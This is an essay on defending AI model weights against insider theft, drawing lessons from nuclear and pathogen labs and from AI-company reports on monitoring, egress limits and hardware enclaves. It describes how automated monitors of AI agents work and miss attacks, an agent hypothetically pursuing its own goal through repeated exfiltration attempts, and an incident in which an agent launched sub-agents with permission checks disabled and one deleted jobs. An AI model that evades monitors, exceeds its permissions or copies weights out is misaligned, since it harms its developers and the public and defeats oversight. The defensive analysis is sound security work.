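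If some requests fool nearly every approver and others fool none, a thief gains little by resending the same request. In the extreme case, 40% of malicious requests would always pass and the rest never would, so three attempts with one request would succeed 40% of the time instead of the 78% given by the formula. A thief can get closer to 78% by rewriting the request and waiting for a different approver.

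The formula also assumes that a refusal has no consequences for the thief, which depends on what approvers do when they are suspicious. If they report every flagged request to security staff, the thief may not get a second attempt. But since more than 99% of flags in the example concern honest colleagues, an approver will be tempted to send the request back and ask for a better explanation. Honest researchers will appreciate this, but a thief will learn what the approver wanted to read, and the next attempt will be more likely to pass.

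### Work that AI agents add

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can greatly increase reviewers' workload. In February 2026 Anthropic reported using Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding, generating data and other agent work. If, for example, agents let each engineer contribute ten times as much code, someone who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would need ten hours a day to do it with the same care.

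No public data shows how fast requests for weights are growing. They could grow more slowly than code contributions, since many programs never touch a model's weights. But agents also run experiments, and experiments on models often need the weights. Suppose agents raise the number of requests in the earlier example from 10,000 to 100,000, while the number of malicious ones stays at one. The same approvers would raise 1,000 false alarms a year, and about 0.06% of the flagged requests would be malicious. Reading all the requests at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, which is full-time work for four or five people.

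An agent controlled by a thief or pursuing its own goal could also make many more attempts than a person. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of slipping through, a thousand independent attempts would give the agent a 63% chance of at least one success. A thousand requests from one account would be easy to notice if somebody counted them, but harder to notice among requests from thousands of honest agents.

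Anthropic has responded much as banks did, by having software do the first review. According to its February 2026 report, a version of Claude checked at least 10% of the code changes and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and an automated tool summarized the remaining flags. A researcher then read the summaries, along with about 20 full records a week.

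In tests, the first model caught 91% of 187 subtle simulated attacks and all or nearly all of those in three smaller sets. That is far better than the 60% in the example, and software does not get bored. But the simulated attacks may have been easier to recognize than real ones, and Anthropic had not tested the second model, which could discard a true alarm along with the false ones. Neither the software nor the staff had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was worried about. The researcher at the end of the process, like the approvers, was therefore reading one harmless case after another.

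## Research organisations and the cost of delay

Every check takes time, and people mind the wait most when their careers depend on results. A scientist who is first with a result may gain a promotion or a reputation, while a crew servicing a warhead gains little by finishing early. The nuclear organisations most like an AI company are therefore the laboratories that design the weapons. Their scientists rely heavily on computer simulations instead of test explosions, so many of their most valuable secrets are files, as model weights are.

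### The 1999 review of the weapons laboratories

In March 1999, amid allegations that China had obtained American warhead designs, President Clinton asked his intelligence advisory board to examine security at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. A four-person panel led by former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. It published its findings that June as *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999).

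The laboratories guarded objects much better than information. The panel found some isolated weaknesses in their fences, guards and alarms, but thought the laboratories had developed some of the most advanced security technology in the world. Their control of classified documents was so poor that they periodically declared thousands lost. The department had cut its security spending by about a third in the decade before the review.

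Many officials told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that scientific culture made security rules harder to enforce. Physicists resented taking orders from administrators, few of whom understood their work. The board saw some logic in this resentment, because an administrator who only vaguely understands a project cannot easily tell which rules burden it unreasonably. A security officer at an AI company has the same difficulty judging a request to debug a checkpoint.

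Staff who disliked a reform could usually outlast it. The department had nine secretaries in 22 years, and new leaders often dropped their predecessors' plans. In 1990 a task force recommended extensive changes to security, but little came of its recommendations because a new administration with other priorities arrived two years later. It was also hard to hold anyone responsible. One laboratory, Sandia, answered to nine security organizations within the department.

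The panel did not accept that good science requires poor security. It said that NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had advanced technology while keeping a "respectable" security record. It called the contrast a controlled experiment "of a sort", which overstates the evidence, because the panel gave no figures for thefts at any of these organizations and DARPA mostly pays other people to do research. Foreign spies may also have tried harder to get warhead designs than most of what NASA had.

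In 2000 Congress put the laboratories under a new, partly independent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which was one of two arrangements the panel had suggested. That same year, two hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and later turned up behind a copying machine in a secure area. According to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000), Rudman thought the episode showed how little of his panel's advice the department had followed.

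### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee, an American engineer from Taiwan, worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. During the 1990s he copied a large collection of weapons files onto portable tapes. The most detailed account of his method comes from the officials responsible for prosecuting him, Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh. Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Statement for the Record*, described these steps:

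1. In 1993 and 1994, Lee saved classified files on the laboratory's secure network with a command that labeled them unclassified.
2. He sent them to the open network through a machine meant for moving unclassified work. From there, anyone with his password could have reached them over the internet.
3. Scientists in X Division did not have their own tape drives and needed a computer specialist's help to copy files to tape. Lee went to a colleague in another division, who showed him how to use the drive on the colleague's computer.
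4. By 1997 the laboratory let staff attach tape drives directly to secure machines. Lee did so and made another tape with newer data.

The copying took nearly 40 hours over 70 days, and the files were equivalent to about 400,000 pages. The originals stayed where they were. The network recorded the transfers under Lee's user number, but nobody connected the records until 1999, when investigators searched his office and found a list of the files.

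The shortage of tape drives had worked as a crude two-person rule, because a scientist who wanted a tape had to involve a specialist. Lee avoided the specialist by asking a colleague who had no reason to be suspicious, and after the 1997 change he needed no one's help. In December 1998 officials barred him from X Division and its computers. According to Reno and Freeh, he then asked the computer help desk to reactivate his account but did not mention the ban, and the staff, who had not heard about it, agreed. He used the account to delete files.

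Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but never with espionage. According to a House speech in the Congressional Record (2000), 39 of the counts alleged that he had intended to injure the United States and help a foreign country. The other 20 alleged that he had unlawfully obtained or kept defense information.

He pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts. According to the *Transcript of Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000), he admitted that he had used an unsecured computer to download a file onto a tape, knew he was not allowed to have the tape outside X Division, and deliberately kept it. He also swore that he had never given the tapes to an unauthorized person or intended to. The government dropped the other 58 counts, and the judge sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served.

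Judge James Parker apologized to Lee for the "unfair manner" in which the executive branch had held him, according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*. Lee had spent about nine months in solitary confinement before any trial. An FBI agent had also given the court incorrect testimony about what Lee told his colleague when asking to use the computer. Critics accused the government of singling Lee out because of his ethnicity, which Reno and Freeh denied. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him to the press.

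Senators who thought Lee had done something serious also harshly criticised the investigation, which was originally about how China had obtained data on the W-88 warhead. At the hearing published as *The Wen Ho Lee Matter* (U.S. Senate, 2001), Senator Richard Bryan said 546 government offices had received information on the warhead, so the list of suspects should have been much longer. He added that Lee had signed forms in 1995 consenting to a search of his computers. Investigators could have found the copied files years earlier.

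Nobody has publicly established why Lee made the tapes or whether anyone else saw them. Seven were missing, and just before his plea he revealed that he had also made copies. He said he had thrown the tapes away, but the FBI searched a landfill and did not find them. The government could not confirm that the information was safe, even though Lee was cooperating and it had a full record of what he had taken. An AI company that discovered an unauthorized copy of its weights after five years would be in the same position.

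### The shutdown over two disks

In July 2004 an inventory at Los Alamos showed that two classified computer disks were missing. Days later, a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. The director, Peter Nanos, suspended nearly all the laboratory's work on July 16 and told staff, "If I have to restart the Laboratory with 10 people, I will."

The Energy Department found that the two "missing" Los Alamos disks had never existed and that someone had only recorded bar codes for them, and the FBI agreed, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed*. Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that the laboratory might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not "falsified" an inventory sheet to show that the disks were there.

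Los Alamos put the cost of its shutdown at $121 million, and the NNSA put it at no more than $370 million. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives an example of why the figures differ so much. If a unit spends $10,000 a day on wages and a tenth of its work is still suspended, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day as the cost of the shutdown, while the NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the last activity resumed. The GAO thought neither total was accurate, because for most of the shutdown nobody had recorded how employees spent their time.

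Most low-risk work, such as administration, resumed within about a month. The most hazardous activities, including work with classified disks, mostly restarted between October 2004 and February 2005. The delay was expensive, but little research was permanently lost. Several weapons programs postponed important steps, but nearly all had caught up by September 2005, according to their managers.

The shutdown infuriated staff, some of whom put a bumper sticker on their cars that read "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (2004). Holian (2004), a physicist at the laboratory, argued in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* that its injury rate was lower than at comparable laboratories, and that the shutdown would drive away young scientists. He used the injury figures to answer the charge of carelessness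 about safety, but conceded that there were no comparable statistics on security.

The laboratory's head of safety replied in the same magazine that the director had stopped work because he had little confidence that the laboratory knew what its risks were (McAtee, 2005, *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*). This explanation has some support, since staff found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns during the shutdown. They considered 430 urgent enough to fix before the affected work could resume.

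The shutdown may also have made the laboratory less safe for a while. A letter in Physics Today's *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* gave the accident rate as 2.0 for the first half of 2004 and 2.5 for the first nine months. If staff worked similar hours throughout, the rate for July to September was about 3.5. The letter attributed the increase to stress and rushed deadlines. Alternatively, frightened employees may have reported minor injuries they would previously have ignored.

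The most useful security improvement was keeping fewer classified items in fewer places, which left the laboratory with fewer records to get wrong. This did not require a shutdown. In late 2003, after earlier reports of missing disks, the laboratory began moving files onto secure networks and destroying the disks and drives that had held them. According to GAO, this reduced the number of classified items from more than 80,000 to about 35,000 while research continued. During the shutdown, the laboratory destroyed another 15,000 and put the remaining 20,000 in 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them daily.

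### A reputation for care

These problems may not be limited to scientists, since soldiers in charge of actual weapons are not reliably careful either. A bomber at Minot was wrongly loaded, and missile officers at Malmstrom, whose work involved no research, cheated on monthly tests.

The passing mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to help decide promotions, so many officers believed they needed 100% every time. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James concluded that the demand for perfection had created a climate of fear. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force also made the tests pass/fail, so that a perfect score no longer helped anyone's career.

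The cheating scandal at Malmstrom weakens the idea that an organisation can borrow a strict culture along with a strict rule. Cheating on a test is much less serious than mishandling a missile, and most of the officers apparently knew the material well enough to pass honestly. But at Malmstrom, as at Los Alamos, people evaded a check that got in the way of something their employer rewarded. An AI company that promotes researchers for fast results, and also expects them to question each other's access to weights, should expect some evasion too.

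### Laboratories where the material multiplies

Pathogen research resembles AI research more closely in one respect. A thief can take a tiny sample of a bacterium and grow more, and the original culture, like a copied weights file, shows no obvious loss.

In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. Genetic evidence connected the spores to a flask in his care, but in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

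If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was an approved expert with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. Investigators noted that he spent unusually long hours alone in his laboratory at night shortly before the mailings. Under a rule against working alone, a second person would have been there to see what he was doing.

In February 2009, the institute suspended most of its work on dangerous pathogens to count its stock, because a spot check had found 20 vials of a virus in a box where the records listed 16. Over about four months, staff found more than 9,000 vials that were not in the database. Many had been left by researchers who had moved on. The count improved the catalog, but it could not show whether anyone had ever taken a drop from a vial and put the vial back.

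That year the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended against counting vials of living biological agents, which it thought was unreliable and would create a false sense of security. It advised laboratories to record which agents they had, where they kept them, who had access to them and why. An AI company could keep a similar record for its weights, and would learn more from it than from checking that the files were still there.

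In 2009, a government advisory board on biosecurity also considered screening all such researchers through a national reliability program like the one for people who handle nuclear weapons. It advised against this because there was little evidence that such programs could identify a dangerous insider, and because the burden might drive good scientists out of the field. Neither body called for a two-person rule in every laboratory, though both reports appeared during a lively debate about one.

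Supporters of the rule could cite safety as well as security. Someone who faints in a protective suit or is stuck by a needle needs help quickly, and a second person may notice a torn glove that the wearer has missed. Opponents replied that the second person is also exposed to the pathogen. In a small room with infected animals and sharp instruments, a companion with nothing to do could get in the way and cause an accident.

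The other objection was workload. Cells and infected animals need attention at night and on weekends. Suppose ten researchers each spend 20 hours a week in a high-containment laboratory. If every hour requires an extra person only to watch, the laboratory needs 200 more hours of work a week, or five more full-time employees. If the researchers can work in pairs on their own experiments, it needs far fewer extra hours, but each researcher then pays only partial attention to the other. Even an attentive witness might not see someone take a tiny amount of material.

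Some of these objections do not apply to model weights. A second person who joins a computer session from another desk is in no danger, and software can record every command, whereas a camera can easily miss a droplet. The workload objection does apply, because a four-hour debugging session takes eight hours of skilled labor if a trained colleague has to watch all of it.

### Isolation and speed at AI companies

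AI companies have to weigh these costs while competing with each other. Anthropic, for example, has tried to find out whether its researchers could work on networks with no outside connection. This isolation would make weights much harder to steal remotely, but it would also cut researchers off from the outside software and online services they use all day, unless someone first checked what they needed and brought it in.

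Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase by May 15, 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed it to September 30 to free the people involved for a broader program of security improvements, which it thought would do more good in the meantime. Anthropic also wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, a period in which it said powerful AI might arrive.

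On October 19 the company reported that it had broadly completed the phase. It had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, and had spent most of the effort running workloads on it to measure the lost productivity. It had given less attention to physical security. The company planned to run inference (using models to answer requests) in isolated environments "in the near future", but announced no date for moving its researchers there.

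Another project in the same program progressed further. Anthropic built a prototype to check that answers from its production systems come from a particular set of weights, and in the process began digitally signing all model inputs and outputs in its internal traffic. This guards against tampering more than theft. It was probably easier to introduce because it runs in the background and does not require researchers to change how they work.

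A company has reason to measure lost productivity first, because it needs that number to decide whether isolation is worthwhile. A hypothetical company six months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about 18 days of progress a year if isolation slowed its research by 5%. If the rival stole its weights, it would lose its whole lead of about 180 days. Isolation would therefore save as much lead time as it loses, on average, if it reduced the yearly chance of such a theft by ten percentage points. If it slowed research by 20%, it would have to reduce the chance by 40 points. Anthropic has not published what it measured, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for Anthropic.

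The example also leaves out harm to outsiders, which might matter far more than the lead. A rival that steals a model does not necessarily learn how to train the next one, so the theft might shorten the lead by less than the full six months.

Groups that write security standards take the same pressure into account. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from leading AI companies, is working out how to reach RAND's highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the task force's work has to be sensitive to competitive pressure and the need to maintain the speed of innovation. The draft standard concentrates on preparations that take years, such as secure buildings and specialized chips. A company that had finished these preparations could switch to full protection within six months of deciding to.

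This arrangement lets companies postpone much of the lost productivity until they think the danger justifies it. That is sensible if they can recognize the danger at least six months ahead. If a capable state acts before then, full protection will come too late. The task force hopes to make the highest security level available by 2028 or 2029, while Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. On its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology), the task force thought it likely that, without a change of course, AI research would be automated before companies reached that level.

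Competition has also changed what companies promise. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. The company then dropped that commitment and turned its stricter security goals into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company argued a developer who slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. The policy still commits Anthropic to trying to match a competitor's better protections if the costs are comparable.

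Williams and Freund largely accepted this argument and thought it better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought that if competition really is the obstacle, Anthropic should press harder for regulation that binds everyone.

The argument applies more strongly to pausing than to security. A company that pauses gives up progress and gets little back if its competitors carry on, whereas protecting its weights gives the company much of the benefit, because its work becomes harder for those competitors to take.

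### When waiting is worth it, and who pays

A delay can prevent the loss of a secret if it comes before somebody copies it, but stopping work afterwards can only prevent further losses. The shutdown at Los Alamos could not have brought back a stolen disk, though it might have kept someone from losing another. Checking first whether the two disks had ever existed would have cost very little compared with the shutdown.

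The earlier example of 10,000 requests a year can be used to estimate roughly how much waiting is reasonable. Suppose each hour of waiting costs $500 in lost work and idle equipment (an illustrative figure, like the others here). If every request takes an hour to approve, the delay costs $5 million a year. Approvers who stop 60% of malicious requests for weights worth $100 million save an average of $60 million each time a thief asks, so the delay is worth its cost if a thief asks at least once every 12 years. If each approval takes an eight-hour working day, the delay costs $40 million a year, and a thief would have to ask at least once every 18 months to justify it.

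Some approval delays cost far more than the average. A researcher waiting for one approval can usually do something else, so the real cost may be close to zero. But if a crashed training run leaves 10,000 chips idle at $3 an hour each, an eight-hour wait costs $240,000. Approvers will also feel the most pressure to grant these urgent requests without proper checks, and a thief who knows this may wait for a crash before making one.

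The people who ordered the shutdown at Los Alamos did not pay for most of it, because the government reimbursed the University of California, which ran the laboratory, for nearly all the costs. The NNSA moved to refuse reimbursement of $14.3 million, according to GAO, and cut the university's fee by $5.8 million over the security failures, according to SpaceWar. Together these amounts come to about $20 million, or 17% of the laboratory's own estimate of the shutdown's cost. Holian quoted the director as telling staff that powerful members of Congress did not believe scientists could be trusted. A director in that position had more reason to fear another missing disk than months of lost research.

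Los Alamos had reason to delay too much, but an AI company has nearly the opposite incentive. It loses money when chips sit idle or products are late, and its researchers see rivals publish first. Much of the harm from a theft of model weights, however, would fall on outsiders, who have no say in how long an approval takes.

A security rule that applied to every leading developer would remove some of that pressure, because no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by obeying it. Foreign competitors might still gain. Slower research would also make the public wait longer for any benefits, as happens when a laboratory that develops vaccines closes for four months to inventory its vials.

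## Limiting what any approved person can copy

Even a patient and independent approver will sometimes misjudge a colleague and approve a thief, so a company needs controls that still work after a wrong approval. An egress limit slows copying of the weights, even by someone with permission to open them. Hardware isolation lets people use the weights without being able to read them.

### Thirteen minutes or three months

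The time it takes to copy a file over a network depends on the size of the file and how fast the network lets data out:

transfer time = file size ÷ permitted rate

A model with two trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up eight trillion bits, or one terabyte. Copying it out takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. The table compares this file with two smaller ones, and all three are illustrative.

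| File | 10 gigabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-trillion-parameter model, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Ten-billion-parameter model, 5 gigabytes | 4 seconds | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
| Training code, 100 megabytes | under 1 second | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |

Limits on outgoing data protect large models well, small models poorly and most other secrets hardly at all. A limit would have done little to stop Linwei Ding, who took documents from Google. But limits have an advantage over approving sessions one by one, because a device on the outgoing cable counts all the data that passes, so a thief gains nothing by spreading the theft over 50 approved sessions.

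A thief with 93 days can still finish, so the limit helps only if somebody notices in that time. If security staff have a chance *d* of noticing the theft on any given day, and the copy takes *T* days, then:

chance that the theft succeeds = (1 − d)^T

A slow connection gives little protection if nobody monitors it. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes 93 days succeeds less than 1% of the time. It succeeds 39% of the time if the daily chance is 1%, and 91% of the time if the daily chance is 0.1%.

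If a theft had a 3.2% chance of being noticed each day, the 93-day limit would stop about 95% of thefts before the thief had the whole file. Approvers of weights could then make mistakes as often as the bank's checkers in the earlier comparison, instead of having to make them 20 times less often.

This assumes that an incomplete file is worthless and that each day gives a new chance to detect the copying, which is probably too optimistic. If the monitoring software doesn't flag the traffic on the first day, it may well miss it on the ninetieth.

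Companies sometimes fail to notice what happens on their most sensitive machines. In an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. No automated system was monitoring any of the agents, and according to ai.rud.is, the company found out only because the jobs were gone. If the agent had copied data off the machines instead, nothing would have been missing. An egress limit would at least have applied to that traffic, even with no one monitoring it.

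### How much data has to leave

A company cannot set its limit at one megabit per second if the same machines send answers to millions of customers. Suppose 20 million people each receive 10,000 words a day, at six bytes a word. Their answers come to 1.2 terabytes a day, which is more than the whole model in the example. A limit that allowed this much traffic would also allow the weights to leave in about 20 hours, if a thief could use all of it. (These figures are illustrative.)

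In the 2024 Redwood Research post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a company may be able to set a much lower limit for its most capable model. To get the best model for a given amount of computing, developers train it on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Greenblatt expected such a model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, since a company with more demand than that would have done better to train a larger model. Most of those tokens would be text the model reads, which doesn't have to leave the data center.

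The two-trillion-parameter model would train on about 40 trillion tokens. If it generated as many over its lifetime, at two bytes each, its output would total 80 terabytes, or 80 times the size of its weights.

Greenblatt proposed to shrink the answers with a weaker model that the company would not mind losing. One copy runs inside the protected data center and another outside, and both make the same predictions for each token. The inside machines send only the information needed to correct those predictions. In Greenblatt's optimistic case this takes a tenth of a bit per token, so the 80 terabytes would shrink to half a terabyte. The company could then cap the total data that ever leaves at less than the size of the weights, so that no thief could get the whole uncompressed file out over the network.

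Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, thought there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out any theft that didn't breach the data center's physical security, and about a 60% chance that limiting and compressing the output would be a useful line of defense. How well this works depends heavily on how many tokens each model produces, which companies generally do not publish. The argument is also weaker for cheaper models, because companies often design them to produce far more text for their size.

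*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models. A less capable model writes the customer's answer and sends short questions to the stronger one, which replies with only a few bits. The stronger model then needs to send out very little data, though customers would presumably get worse answers than if it wrote them itself.

A thief probably could not hide data in all of a company's outgoing traffic. Redwood Research points out that customers would notice if a large share of their answers became strange or useless. Inference verification, which checks that outgoing answers really came from the model, could leave even less room for hidden data.

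### Smaller files and pocket drives

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which could shorten a theft from months to days. The estimate starts from 16 bits per parameter. The four-bit file in the example is already a quarter of that size, so the 93 days would shrink to about 23 days with the least compression in that range and about four with the most.

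The main tests used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the right factor for a very large model is uncertain. But a company that bases its limit on the size of the file on its disks will overestimate how much time it has. It should base the limit on the smallest version of the weights that would still be worth stealing.

An egress limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. Greenblatt suggested a data center with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch each other. This is close to the rule for nuclear maintenance, and it may be more practical than putting a witness beside every researcher, because few people need to enter a data center in person.

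Some legitimate transfers move as much data as a theft would. If a company trains a model at one site and serves customers from five others, it has to copy the full weights to each of the five. With a limit of one megabit per second, each transfer would take three months, so the company must either raise the limit or carry the weights on a drive.

### Anthropic's limits so far

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 and said they were more specific to model weights than many of its other new controls, which followed common practice. In its longer report that month, Anthropic called the limits experimental and said they had already forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which made suspicious traffic easier to detect.

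In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the limits made attempts to take multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, which falls short of its original aim of making such a theft very difficult. The limits were still among its ten listed controls in August. Anthropic has not published the rate it permits, so outsiders cannot work out whether a theft would take hours or months.

Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect. One reason it gave in the August report, according to ai.rud.is, is that it keeps adding computers from providers whose security is not equally mature, and each new site is another place from which weights could leave. Another is that it is closing off other ways to misuse its models, such as training a copy on their answers, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

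The 2025 report said Anthropic might eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection, and described egress limits as a step in that direction. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company tested a prototype of such a network in 2026, then listed the controls it would need and began introducing them in its working systems. In October the company also added goals for the physical security of data centers, because it was starting to build its own.

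### Using weights without reading them

A model normally runs on accelerators, chips designed for its calculations, which sit inside an ordinary computer called the host. Anyone with full control of the host can usually read the data the accelerators are processing. Encrypting the weights on disk doesn't prevent this, because the host decrypts them before use. An approved session on such a machine can therefore give the requester plaintext access, which means they can read the unencrypted weights and copy them.

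Hardware isolation takes this ability away from the host and everyone who uses it. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires accelerators that decrypt the weights only inside themselves. A request to the model would go through roughly these steps:

1. Before anyone can use the model, engineers test the program that will run it, and an authorized person adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The accelerator will not run a program without a valid signature.
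2. When the accelerator starts up, it checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature, and keeps a record of what it has loaded.
3. It signs this record with a key that the manufacturer put in the chip. Engineers call this attestation. It lets a distant computer check which chip it is connected to, and what software the chip started with, without relying on the host.
4. A key server compares the record with a list of approved configurations. If they match, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only that chip can read.
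5. The accelerator blocks the host from its memory and only then decrypts the weights.
6. The user's request arrives encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts it and works out the answer. If the model needs several accelerators, they check each other's identities and encrypt everything they exchange.
7. The accelerator encrypts the answer before the host can read that memory again. The answer then leaves through the egress limit.

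(The draft does not specify a key server, but this is a common way to arrange it.)

An administrator who controls the host sees only encrypted data. Someone who stole permission to install software, like the deployment token that thieves used against Binance in October 2026, would still need a valid signature for the new program.

### Inside a weight enclave

The draft places these accelerators in weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that run only authorized code. The design is meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The enclaves are part of a larger company network with no outside connection, where researchers and AI models can test new code more freely but have no direct access to the protected weights.

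The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so nobody can open a session there and type commands. The researcher who earlier asked for four hours with a damaged checkpoint would instead ask to run a particular program. They would write it to look for damaged values, try it on an unimportant model outside the enclave, and submit it for testing and signing. The program would then run in the enclave and send back a short report, without giving the researcher plaintext access.

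Approving each program fixes much of what was wrong with approving a session, because the approver can read exactly what it will do. It is also slow, since each new question may need another program and signature. A company could save time by approving general diagnostic tools in advance and letting researchers change the settings. But more capable tools are also more useful to a thief. For instance, a thief could copy all the weights by repeatedly running a tool that prints any chosen weight.

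*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a US government program, would leave more room for free exploration. It is by Nevo, who worked on the RAND report that defined the five security levels. The proposal suggests transfer limits and carefully checked interfaces for staff who use weights, and networks with no outside connection for those who need the most flexible access. Researchers on those networks could type whatever they liked but could not send the results outside. This would be easier to work with than the draft's ban, but the company would depend more on stopping people from carrying data out of the building.

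The draft also requires hardware at the edge of each enclave to enforce the egress limit, so an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise it. Each company chooses a limit that suits its models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a company would otherwise need different controls. To reduce the output, they suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning, summarizing results before they leave, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

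The draft is mainly for a company whose best models do AI research internally. That company has an easier problem than one with 20 million customers, because its research network does not serve the public. An internal model could sit behind a very low limit, but the limit would protect little if the company also ran the same weights on a public service. Anthropic's public Fable 5 shares its weights with the restricted Mythos 5, so isolating only the machines that run Mythos 5 would leave a thief another way to get the weights.

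The draft requires each enclave to be in a single building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model at several sites the way companies do now, because that method requires the sites to exchange updates constantly. The draft mentions exchanging updates once a day by drive for one kind of training, but calls the idea speculative.

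### Warhead locks and encrypted weights

Encrypted weights resemble a nuclear weapon with a coded lock because a thief cannot use either. The draft also suggests that a chip could erase its secrets if it detects tampering, much as some crews can disable a weapon they are about to lose.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI weights is that a weapon can stay locked for its whole life, while an AI company has to decrypt its weights every time a machine loads them. The weights then stay unencrypted inside the chips for as long as the model is answering requests, and a large service may use thousands of chips in several buildings. If a thief gets the unencrypted weights out of those chips, the stolen copy has no lock, whereas a stolen warhead is still locked.

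Changing the code also protects weights less than it protects weapons. The military can put a new code on a weapon in its possession, which makes the old code useless. An AI company can encrypt its own files with a new key, but a thief who has already copied the old encrypted file can still open it if the old key leaks a year later.

### What current chips cannot do

Companies cannot yet buy accelerators that meet all of the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code. The draft would have the accelerator control both itself, so that breaking into the host would not be enough to bypass these protections. The newest Nvidia document the draft cites is from August 2025, so later chips may meet more of the requirements.

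Physical access is another weakness, because commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. This gives some support to the critic who thought that a team inside a cloud provider's data center could extract Anthropic's weights, but it does not show that doing so would be as easy as he believed.

The draft calls for tamper protection around every part of the chip that handles unencrypted data. It also calls for shielded racks, because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a well-equipped spy may be able to interpret. The shielding would have to cut the power of these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth.

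Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations in a harmful way. Suppose one signed operation moves numbers between parts of memory, and another sends out a block of memory as the answer. A model may need both. An attacker who controls the host and can choose the order in which the operations run might use them to send out weights instead of an answer. Each operation would still have a valid signature, even though nobody had approved the combination.

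The draft describes two possible remedies. The chip could check that operations run only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or engineers could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. This wouldn't require waiting for chip makers, but it would complicate the software. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. I think interpretability would be especially hard to police, since its purpose is to give people information about the inside of a model.

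Better chips will take years, because manufacturers must design these features in before production starts. Nevo wants the US government to pay for the research and release some of its anti-tampering technology, which it has sometimes kept from companies. According to the proposal, no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a determined operation by the most capable states.

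A dishonest researcher is a much weaker opponent than a state, and a company can take some precautions against dishonest researchers without new chips. It can stop giving people interactive sessions with the weights, require signatures on the programs that use them, and limit outgoing data. Serving a finished model (inference) is probably the easiest activity to restrict first, because it uses the same few programs every day, while researchers keep needing new ones. Nevo's proposed pilot facilities would run finished models before anyone tried to train a large one there, and Anthropic also plans to isolate inference first.

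### Who signs the code and sets the limit

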